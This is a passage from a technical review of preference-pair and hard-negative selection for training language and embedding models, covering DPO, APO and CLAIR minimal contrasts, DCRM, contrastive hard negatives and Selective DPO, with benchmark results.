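- **Stronger Preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, which was always the chosen one, and Llama's answer was the rejected one.

They trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives: SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, a paired version of a loss called KTO, and two versions of their own Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). DPO only pushes the chosen answer further ahead of the rejected one, so it can lower the probability of both (likelihood displacement). APO also specifies the direction in which each probability should move. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards $\beta\log\rho(y_w)$ and $\beta\log\rho(y_l)$, the two losses are

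$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. Which to use depends on how good the model already is. If its own answers usually score 9 out of 10, and the pairs contrast answers that score 8 and 6, making the chosen answers more likely could make the model worse.

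The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on it before this training. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of 18 checkpoints and for the average of all 18.

| Pairs | Shared tokens | DPO, best | DPO, average | APO-zero, best | APO-zero, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 0.55 | −1.68 | 7.65 | 2.93 |
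| On-policy judge | 39% | 4.00 | 0.56 | 4.65 | 0.02 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1.10 | −0.74 | 0.80 | −1.99 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

CLAIR with APO-zero gained 7.65 points, the most of any combination, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That gain is somewhat inflated because it comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself, but the average gain was also the highest of all the combinations. On a later version of the benchmark, its best and average gains were again the highest, at 5.95 and 4.39 points.

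But the advantage depended on the training objective. With DPO, CLAIR did worse than the on-policy judge pairs on the first version of the benchmark and about as well on the second. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the largest gain came from on-policy judge pairs with APO-down (7.63 points, against 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero). Minimal contrasts may need an objective that explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer.

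The Stronger Preferred pairs show that a stronger model's answers are not enough to explain CLAIR's gain. SFT on those same GPT-4 Turbo answers improved Llama's score by 2.45 points at best and 0.49 on average, so the answers were useful, and the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's own. One model wrote all the chosen answers and the other all the rejected ones, so any habit of GPT-4 Turbo's was correlated with the chosen label. CLAIR's revisions leave more of Llama's habits in both answers. The implicit rewards on held-out pairs developed in much the same way for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, so a growing margin did not indicate which model was improving.

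The two answers in a CLAIR pair still differ substantially. The 43% is the number of tokens that occur in both answers divided by the number that occur in either. If both answers have the same number of distinct tokens, they share about 60% of them. The average edit distance was 1,108 characters, compared with 1,258 for the on-policy judge pairs. Overlap alone also doesn't predict the results, because the off-policy pairs shared fewer tokens than the Stronger Preferred pairs but hurt performance less.

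D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also did not test order. They trained each model on one kind of pair throughout, so their experiment only addresses which pairs to use.

### Learning from user edits

When people correct a model's draft, they create much the same kind of pair without a stronger model. The draft $y$ is the rejected answer and the edited text $y'$ is the chosen one. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, asked whether the Bradley–Terry formula still holds when one answer is an edited version of the other. They assume that users satisfy a "balance equation":

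$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

where $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If the best policy is ten times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are ten times as likely to edit $y$ into $y'$ as the reverse. The same two texts can form a pair in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user changes it to $y'$, or the model writes $y'$ and the user changes it to $y$. Given that one of these happened, the probability of the first is

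$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big((c(x,y) - c(x,y'))/\beta\big)$$

where $c$ is the expected amount of editing that an answer needs. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with less editing as the reward.

In theory, DPO and SFT on the edited texts also have different limits. If a user produces the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$, one round of editing leaves at most a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the distance between the model and the best policy. SFT copies the edited texts, so it can't remove the remaining distance. DPO learns from the direction of the edit and has no such limit in theory, but it may need very many pairs if the drafts cover the possible answers poorly.

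In the experiments, Qwen3 32B played the user and edited summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B to fit hidden preferences. A "strong" user enforced all the preferences, and a "weak" user enforced only some of them at a time. The table shows how much editing a strong user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
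|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory suggests, SFT on summaries worked much better with the strong user's edits than with the weak user's. DPO did best on the emails, but on summaries with strong edits it did worse than no training. Misra and colleagues tried many settings, but the DPO models still tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the team cut off the repetitions in every method's outputs before scoring.

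A user's edit doesn't always make a minimal contrast, either. The strong user changed about 0.95 tokens for every token in the untrained model's summary, which amounts to rewriting it. The emails needed about half as much editing. DPO did better on the emails, where the pairs shared more text, and on summaries it did better with the weak user's smaller edits. This fits the argument for minimal contrasts, although four datasets from two tasks can't establish it. Adding the SFT loss helped greatly with the summaries, much as CLAIR worked best with APO-zero. On the emails, it made no real difference with strong edits and did harm with weak ones.

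### Inserting a single flaw

One can also make near-identical pairs by adding errors to a good answer. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model solve maths problems and then insert errors, such as a wrong number or a missing term, into single steps of its correct solutions. Each edit changed only about ten tokens.

Qwen2 7B scored 52.2% on the MATH benchmark before training. It reached 58.2% with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, 58.1% with edited pairs, and 59.9% with both, though the combination used more pairs. The edited pairs were no better than ordinary ones overall, but they seemed to teach something different, because training that included them reduced wrong substitutions and omitted terms, while ordinary DPO did not. Xu and colleagues added a loss term to support the correct solution because training on near-identical pairs can easily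 lower its probability. Without this term, the combined score was 59.4%.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses how large the flaw should be. It had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite good answers to include errors of four levels of severity, then trained the model to avoid them. Before training, the model averaged 64.3 on tests of maths, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness.

| Inserted errors | Average score |
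|---|---|
| minor | 66.4 |
| moderate | 67.4 |
| major | 68.5 |
| critical (almost entirely wrong) | 64.4 |

Larger flaws in the rejected answer helped more, up to the point where almost nothing in it was right. The training used KTO, which doesn't need paired answers, so the result is mainly about which bad answers are useful. With DPO, a mix of inserted errors raised the average to 69.4, compared with 64.8 for UltraFeedback's original rejected answers.

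Several recent projects build their pairs this way. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes about 130,000 pairs for *MediPhi*, a family of small medical models. GPT-4o made each rejected answer "marginally wrong" with one randomly chosen type of error. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) covers extracting information from two narratives, and its rejected answers omit, add or replace items. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) uses five error types for safety training on text and images. *What Broke & Why* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate websites. It pairs two actions on the same page, such as setting a task's priority to "High" or "Low", instead of two whole attempts.

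However, inserting a flaw can also introduce irrelevant differences. Rao and colleagues noticed that outputs with inserted hallucinations were often shorter, so length could have become a clue to the label. In the medical dataset, verbose or badly spelled answers are "wrong" in a different sense from those with a factual error, and a model trained on all of them learns to avoid all of these faults.

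### A large quality gap over a small distance

Huang and Goyal turned the argument into a score for each pair. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward model score minus the rejected answer's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between them, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator stands for the useful difference and the denominator for the total difference. A pair scores well if its answers differ greatly in quality but are otherwise similar.

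The earlier date pair has two answers that are identical except for 1914 and 1944, and the essay pair has a short correct answer and a long wrong one. Suppose both pairs have a reward gap of 2, so the numerator is $\sigma(2) - 0.5 = 0.381$. This gap and the other numbers in the example are invented.

| Pair | Token edits | Log-probability difference | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 | 6.9 | 0.381 / 8.9 = 0.043 |
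| Essay | 330 | 150 | 0.381 / 481 = 0.0008 |

The date pair scores about 54 times as high with the same quality gap. A log-probability difference of 6.9 means that the 1914 answer is 1,000 times as likely as the other date under the reference model. For an obscure battle, where the model might assign two dates equal probability, the same edit would score 0.381 / 2 = 0.19. DCRM therefore gives higher scores to pairs with similar probabilities under the reference model. A difference in length lowers the score in two ways, because a longer answer needs more edits and usually has a lower log-probability.

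Across many training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The parts of the formula correlated less strongly: 0.43 for the reward gap, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Beyond a certain level, a higher DCRM brought no further improvement.

Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs. In one dataset, they had five Mistral answers to each prompt. The usual method pairs the best answer with the worst. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead reduced both the average edit distance and the average reward gap, yet AlpacaEval results improved from 19.4% to 21.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 15.5% to 17.4% for Llama 2 7B. Because the answers came from the same pool, this is fairly direct evidence that a somewhat smaller quality gap is worth accepting if the answers differ less in other ways.

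They also labelled one set of Gemma and Mistral answers in two ways. With labels from a reward model, the Llama 3.2 model's win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always chosen, the win rate fell to 10.3%, and the model picked up some of Gemma's habits, such as using emojis. About 30% of the labels differed between the two versions, so worse labels may explain part of the drop. Still, the drop resembles the result for Stronger Preferred, where the label also always favoured the same model.

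It is also a mistake to choose pairs only for their similarity. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward gap and chose the closest pairs among Llama 2's own answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% before training. Removing irrelevant differences doesn't help if it also removes the difference the model should learn. Even a contrast with no irrelevant differences isn't always enough, as Pashler and Mozer found with small differences in saturation.

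### How this fits with starting easy

None of these experiments compared early with late use of minimal contrasts, so the case for using them from the start goes beyond the evidence. It rests on the worry that a model that first learns to value length or style will have to unlearn that preference later. Starting with minimal contrasts means keeping irrelevant differences between the answers few, but the gap in quality can still be large.

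This still allows a curriculum. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first contrasts the best strategy for a problem with the alternatives, then contrasts better and worse solutions that use the same strategy. A curriculum for factual accuracy could likewise begin with the date pair and move on to smaller errors, with the two answers otherwise identical throughout.

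## Hard negatives in contrastive learning

Researchers faced the choice between subtle and obvious contrasts in contrastive learning before they faced it in preference tuning. Contrastive learning trains a model to turn texts, images or other items into vectors, called embeddings, so that matching items lie close together and others far apart. A search engine can then embed a question and return the passages nearest to it.

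Each training example has an anchor (such as a question), a positive that matches it, and one or more negatives that do not. A hard negative closely resembles the positive. *Negative Matters* (Pan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the Latin name for sodium. The positive contains the correct name, "Natrium". An easy negative describes sodium's use in cooking, while a hard one gives the name as "Kalium", the Latin name for potassium.

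### How the losses treat close negatives

The triplet loss compares one positive with one negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max(0,\; d_+ - d_- + \alpha)$$

Here $d_+$ is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive, $d_-$ is the squared distance from the anchor to the negative, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $d_+ = 0.5$. A negative with $d_- = 0.9$ gives a loss of 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A negative with $d_- = 0.6$ gives a loss of 0.1, and one with $d_- = 0.3$ gives a loss of 0.4.

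InfoNCE, the more common loss today, compares the positive with many negatives at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between anchor and positive, $s_j$ is the similarity between anchor and negative $j$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Most of the negatives are usually the positives of other anchors in the same batch. These in-batch negatives need almost no extra computation.

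*Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives the gradients. The pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, and negative $j$ receives the share $e^{s_j/\tau} / \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$ of the total push. Take a positive with a similarity of 0.8 and three negatives with similarities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0. Their shares depend on the temperature:

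| Temperature | Negative at 0.7 | Negative at 0.4 | Negative at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 55.7% | 30.6% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.2% |

InfoNCE therefore emphasises hard negatives even if nobody selects them, and a lower temperature strengthens this emphasis. At a temperature of 0.1, removing the closest negative would shrink the total push on the negatives to about a fifteenth of its size. At a very high temperature, each of the three negatives gets close to a third of the push. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) reports that a loss that weights negatives equally performs much worse.

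### Why the hardest negatives can cause collapse

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a face recognition network from random weights with the triplet loss, using 100 to 200 million photos of about 8 million people. They looked for hard negatives within batches of about 1,800 photos. They warn that choosing the hardest negatives early in training can make the model collapse, giving every face the same embedding.

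This can happen because collapse reduces the loss on any triplet whose negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. Such a triplet has a loss above $\alpha$, which is 0.2 in FaceNet. In a collapsed model all distances are 0, so every triplet has a loss of exactly $\alpha$. In the example above, the loss for the negative at 0.3 would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

Schroff and colleagues instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin. The negative at 0.6 is one of these. Its loss would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 in a collapsed model, so training no longer favors collapse. As the network improves, the faces that fall within this range become more alike, so the difficulty rises without a fixed timetable. Schroff and colleagues name curriculum learning as their inspiration.

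Later work suggests that the danger depends on the setting. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) contrasts FaceNet with a 2017 study by Hermans and colleagues, in which the hardest negatives from batches of only 72 worked best and caused no collapse. The closest of 72 images is usually much less extreme than the closest of 1,800, so the hardest negatives in the two studies were not equally hard. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues, 2020) changed the triplet loss so that training on the hardest negatives worked. The earlier failures therefore depended on the loss as well as the examples, much as the value of CLAIR's pairs depended on the training objective.

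### Hard negatives from the first step

*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) made the difficulty adjustable. The method samples negatives with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s/\tau}$, where $\beta$ sets the hardness (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO). With $\beta = 0$, all negatives are equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, the shares of the push are roughly what InfoNCE would give at half the temperature, so the closest negative's share in the example would rise from 95.2% to 99.8%.

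The training data had no class labels, so a "negative" could show the same kind of object as the anchor. The method includes an approximate correction for such cases. It was more accurate than SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 percentage points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10 the gain was slight and disappeared when there were many negatives. The method also trained faster, needing 60 passes through the data on STL10 to match what SimCLR reached in 400.

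These models had no easy phase, which is evidence that a network doesn't always need one. But the method only reweights the negatives within a batch, so training still included easy negatives.

Raising $\beta$ further did not always help. When the researchers used class labels to choose the positives, which also made the correction more accurate, accuracy kept rising with $\beta$ until it levelled off. The harm from very hard negatives therefore seems to have come mainly from examples wrongly treated as negatives. The team also tried lowering $\beta$ to 0 during training, in effect moving from hard negatives to easy ones. This made the initial $\beta$ matter less, but accuracy was about the same as with the best fixed $\beta$.

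### Correct answers that nobody labelled

Harder negatives brought large gains in text retrieval. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, report these gains on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and passages. They use mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first correct passage comes top, half a point if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. Models trained with random in-batch negatives scored 0.261, and negatives from BM25, a keyword search method, raised this to 0.299. ANCE, which regularly uses the model being trained to search the collection for new negatives, reached 0.330. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes ANCE as a natural, self-paced curriculum, because the model finds harder negatives as it improves.

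However, annotators usually label only a few of the passages that answer a question, so a search for close negatives also finds unlabelled correct passages, known as false negatives. The RocketQA paper on passage retrieval estimated that 70% of the top unlabelled passages were correct. If the closest negative in the numerical example were a correct answer, 95% of the push at a temperature of 0.1 would go in the wrong direction.

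RocketQA used a slower, more accurate model to remove suspected false negatives and scored 0.370. It differed from ANCE in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole gain. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) filters with less computation by keeping only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive has a similarity of 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) adds that, even apart from the problem of false negatives, a model whose negatives are all "almost-positives" may fail to learn good high-level representations.

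### Tests of order and difficulty

Pan and colleagues compared training orders most directly. They had language models write four negatives for each query, ranging from very similar to fairly different, and trained an embedding model based on Mistral 7B for 1,600 steps. The curriculum spent a quarter of the steps on each level of similarity, easiest first. Other runs used the reverse order, a random order, or a single level throughout.

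The easy-to-hard order gave the best and steadiest results on a subset of MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests. The reverse order did worse, and the random order gave fluctuating scores. None of the four fixed difficulty levels did better than the easy-to-hard order, including the hardest, in which training starts hard and stays hard. The two middle levels did better than the easiest and hardest. Pan and colleagues suggest that early in training the model cannot tell the hardest negatives from the positives.

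All of these runs also included in-batch negatives, so even the hardest-level run had easy negatives at every step, and a lack of easy examples can't explain why it fell short. The fixed-level runs had less variety than the curriculum, but the random order had the same variety.

*e5-omni* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit for a model that embeds text, images, audio and video. For each anchor, training first ignores the easiest 10% of negatives, and after 4,000 steps this share gradually rises to 50%. The model found the right audio clip for 37.7% of text queries with this schedule and 36.7% with a fixed share of 30%, a difference of about 44 queries on a test of about 4,400 pairs. The schedule includes hard negatives from the first step and only removes more of the easy ones later, so this result is weak evidence about whether to start with easy negatives.

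A broader comparison gives less support to elaborate treatment of hard negatives. In *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods with the same model, data and training budget. They first tuned the baseline's ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, which raised its average score on 36 datasets from 59.8 to 65.1. Most of the methods did not improve on this tuned baseline. The table shows the baseline and some of the methods.

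| Method | Treatment of negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ordinary InfoNCE | 65.1 |
| LLaVE | extra weight on close negatives | 63.9 |
| EGA | extra weight on close negatives | 64.8 |
| FALCON | learned choice of difficulty during training | 64.8 |
| B3 | hard batches without suspected false negatives | 69.0 |
| B3 with EGA | both | 68.6 |

B3 ranks the training examples with a separate model before training starts. It leaves out the top-ranked candidates as possible false negatives, then fills each batch with examples that are hard negatives for one another. The groups stay the same throughout, so B3 uses hard negatives from start to finish. It was the only method with a large gain. Nobody tested B3 with an easier start, so a curriculum might have improved it further. Still, its gain came from its choice of negatives, while FALCON, which adapts the difficulty during training,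 gained nothing.

Li and colleagues blame the failure of extra weighting partly on false negatives. When they had a language model check 7,200 of the baseline's top search results, about a quarter of those the benchmark counted as wrong were valid. But adding EGA to B3 also lowered the score slightly, despite the filtering, so false negatives may not be the whole explanation. InfoNCE already puts most of its weight on close negatives, so extra weighting may add little.

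Close negatives can also work when each example has only one negative. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) trained a model to place statements of the same opinion close together, whatever their wording. A hard negative kept the anchor's wording but reversed its opinion, and a hard positive kept the opinion but changed the wording. Training with both scored 68.5% on natural data, compared with 66.8% when only the negative was hard and 66.0% when only the positive was. All three did better than training with easy examples. The pretrained model apparently needed no easy phase to benefit from hard examples, although the experiment did not test whether one would have helped further.

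### Difficulty changes during training

A negative that is hard early in training may become easy later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, mixed negatives written by a language model with negatives from an ordinary search. At the start, a generated negative had on average 1.34 times the gradient weight of one from the search. By the end it had less than half a percent of that weight, because the model had learned to recognise generated text by its style. On three of four benchmarks, the mixture did worse than the search negatives alone.

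The remedy resembled the minimal contrasts in preference tuning. A language model first listed the reasons why a passage answered the query, then wrote a version that violated one of them. These rewritten passages, combined with a change to the training loss that discourages using style as a cue, beat the search negatives on all four benchmarks.

A difficulty score from before training can therefore become outdated quickly. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) checks each hard negative during training and replaces it once it becomes easy for the model. In preference tuning, a curriculum that sorts all pairs once at the start relies on scores that can become outdated in the same way.

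### From embeddings to preference pairs

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) shows that DPO is the two-answer case of an InfoNCE-type loss. With a single negative, InfoNCE reduces to $-\log\sigma((s_+ - s_-)/\tau)$, which becomes the DPO loss when implicit rewards replace the scaled similarities.

However, scores in InfoNCE and DPO start from different values. With a temperature of 0.1 and a positive scored at 0.8, InfoNCE gives a single negative scored at 0.7 a gradient weight of 0.27, and one scored at 0 a weight of 0.0003. In DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so DPO initially lacks InfoNCE's built-in emphasis on close negatives.

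DPO has a partial counterpart to FaceNet's collapse. The reference model has a margin of 0 on every pair, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, per pair. A pair that the model ranks wrongly has a higher loss. If training used only the pairs that are currently wrong, the model could therefore lower its loss by returning to the reference model. Including correctly ranked pairs removes this incentive, as semi-hard negatives did in FaceNet.

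Such mixtures are normal in contrastive learning, which usually compares an anchor with many easy negatives alongside its hard ones. DPO compares each rejected answer only with its own chosen answer. Training only on near-identical pairs is therefore more extreme than Pan and colleagues' hardest level. Adding easy pairs to the batch only partly helps, because they usually belong to other prompts.

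Training can also use several rejected answers for each prompt. *HPS* (2025) gives more weight to those closest to the chosen answer. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested the number of negatives in a version of DPO that contrasts images. Three negatives worked better than one, but three chosen only for their similarity to the positive did worse than a more varied set. Variety may therefore matter as well as closeness.

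The lesson about false negatives applies where nobody has compared the two answers. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) used DPO to recommend products, treating items that a user had not interacted with as rejected. The user would probably have liked some of them. Using the one the model rated highest as the rejected item scored 0.0497 on a ranking measure, hardly better than the 0.0491 from using a random one. Drawing at random from the model's top few scored 0.0521.

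In ordinary preference data, a labeller has seen both answers, and the rejected one only has to be worse, not wrong. A rule like the 95% cut-off would therefore throw out valid pairs, such as the pair whose answers differ only in the year, 1914 or 1944.

The largest difference from DPO is that an embedding model, like the hens, only chooses among items that already exist. If a question's similarity to every passage falls by 0.1, the ranking stays the same. But if DPO makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, other answers must become more likely, and the DPO loss does not depend on which ones. Contrastive results therefore transfer more readily to reward models, which also score existing answers, than to DPO.

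## Whether the gain comes from order or from leaving out the hardest pairs

A curriculum that introduces hard pairs slowly also shows the model fewer of them, as the pacing schedule in Kumar and colleagues' safety experiments did. If the hardest pairs do harm, such a curriculum could work just by showing fewer of them, and the order of the other pairs would hardly matter. Testing this requires leaving out the hard pairs and shuffling the rest.

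Gao and colleagues compared the effect of order with the effect of leaving out hard pairs, and conclude that leaving them out matters much more. Their method, Selective DPO, drops about half of a dataset. Their work is the best evidence for the view that some pairs do harm no matter when they appear in training.

### Dropping the pairs a model finds hardest

Gao and colleagues measure how difficult a pair is for the model itself by its learned step, the training step after which the pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4. They measure this only on held-out pairs, so a late learned step means the model trained on other pairs for a long time before what it learned carried over to this one.

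For whole datasets, the researchers use validation loss, which takes less compute to measure. It is the ordinary DPO loss on a held-out pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The loss is 0.13 for a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 2.13 for a margin of −2. To score every pair, they split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half, and score each half with the model trained on the other. They do this three times and average the results, which takes as much training as three passes through the full dataset. The correlation between validation loss and learned step was about 0.93 for each of four models.

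The main experiment used SFT versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The two datasets were UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, a smaller set of about 7,000 high-quality pairs. For each model and dataset, Gao and colleagues compared three runs: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs (half of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla-7k) in random order. A reward model compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

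In the sorted runs, performance declined once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs reduced the win rate by 9.4% overall. Training on only the easy pairs worked about equally well whether they were sorted or shuffled, and both orders worked better than the full dataset in random order. This held for all four models and both datasets. The two shuffled runs are the most useful comparison because neither has a curriculum and only one includes the hard pairs. The researchers tuned the learning rate for the full random run and reused it for the others, so the tuning did not favour their own method.

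They then tested other explanations for the decline, using Mistral 7B and Argilla-7k. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help, as described earlier. To test whether the model was forgetting what it had learned from easy pairs once it saw only hard ones, they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch of the sorted run, but this did not help either. Raising or lowering the learning rate did not prevent or delay the decline.

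Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. If so, larger models should benefit from more of them. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, with ten runs for each size, and fitted a curve to the win rate as training moved through the sorted pairs. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. This is consistent with the capacity explanation, but using more of the sorted data also means training for longer, so part of the trend could reflect how much training each size needs.

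On standard benchmarks, Selective DPO did much better than ordinary DPO. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
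| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

These figures do not separate the effect of selection from the effect of order, because the final version of Selective DPO also sorts the pairs it keeps. The DPO results come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gap. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers, which helps explain why the raw win rates rose more than the length-controlled ones.

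Leaving out hard pairs can also make the model worse at a particular skill. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference tuning, 30.4% after DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the dropped pairs involved maths, and that the model often gave the right number in the wrong format. The other models lost less. Llama scored 6 points below its DPO version, and Qwen and Gemma were within 2.4 points of theirs.

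### What the hardest pairs contain

Gao and colleagues print nine Argilla-7k pairs that they ranked with Mistral. In the three easiest, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is written in a childish voice, with giggles and stage directions. Near the 60% mark, where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding, such as adding very long numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Some of the hardest pairs have the wrong label. In one, the answer should be "yes", "no" or "impossible to say", but the chosen answer is an effusive paragraph about the World Cup and the rejected one is "Yes."

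These examples suggest that a pair can have a high validation loss without being too difficult. A model that has learned from many pairs that the childish voice is bad will get a large negative margin on a held-out pair that labels that voice as better. The loss is high because the pair contradicts the rest of the dataset. The hardest 40% therefore probably includes both difficult pairs with correct labels and mislabelled pairs, which would explain why flipping all the labels in that group did not help. Contradictory labels alone would not obviously explain why larger models benefit from more of the data, so capacity may matter as well.

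Under this measure, a given margin also has to come from fewer differing tokens when the answers are nearly identical. With the $\beta = 0.01$ that Gao and colleagues used, a margin of 0.4 requires the log-probability gap between the two answers to grow by 40, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about $2 \times 10^{17}$. If two long answers are worded differently, this change can be spread over hundreds of tokens. In the date pair, whose answers differ only in 1914 and 1944, nearly all of it would have to come from the year.

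The date pair's margin would therefore probably stay near 0 and its loss near 0.69, even if the model almost always writes 1914. If the scoring models rank 70% of held-out pairs correctly, a pair with a margin near 0 would fall around the 70% mark from easiest to hardest, outside the easiest half. So Selective DPO may drop many near-identical pairs with a large quality gap, which are the pairs to train on if the case for minimal contrasts is right.

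When Gao and colleagues divided the pairs into three levels of difficulty, the gaps in reward model scores and GPT-4 ratings overlapped heavily between levels, so the dropped pairs were not simply the ones with small quality gaps. Evidence for dropping pairs with a high validation loss is therefore not necessarily evidence for dropping pairs whose answers are about equally good.

### Using close pairs without contrasting them

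Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that close pairs can harm DPO training, but they propose changing the loss instead of dropping the pairs. They define difficulty by the gap between the two ratings that already come with the dataset, so a hard pair here is one whose responses have similar ratings.

They first divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, took 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each group separately. The larger the gap, the better the model did on AlpacaEval. Since each model trained on only one group, and the groups were the same size, this difference comes from which pairs were selected.

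They also trained the models on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating. Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% before this training to 2.7% when both answers were good and 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Training on equally rated pairs is therefore not always harmful.

MixDPO first trains the model with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then trains the model with SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs. SFT directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

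To separate the effects of sorting and SFT, Pang and colleagues compared four versions on Llama:

- DPO on all pairs in random order
- DPO on all pairs in sorted order
- DPO in sorted order, stopping before the close pairs
- MixDPO, which replaces DPO on the close pairs with SFT

Sorting improved on random order, and adding the SFT stage further raised the length-controlled win rate with little loss in the raw win rate. These results suggest that order matters more than Gao and colleagues think. But Pang and colleagues did not include a shuffled run without the close pairs, so we can't tell whether sorting still matters once those pairs are removed. The two teams also sorted by different kinds of difficulty.

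The next table gives the main results for Llama 3 8B, with win rates in percent and MT-Bench scores out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
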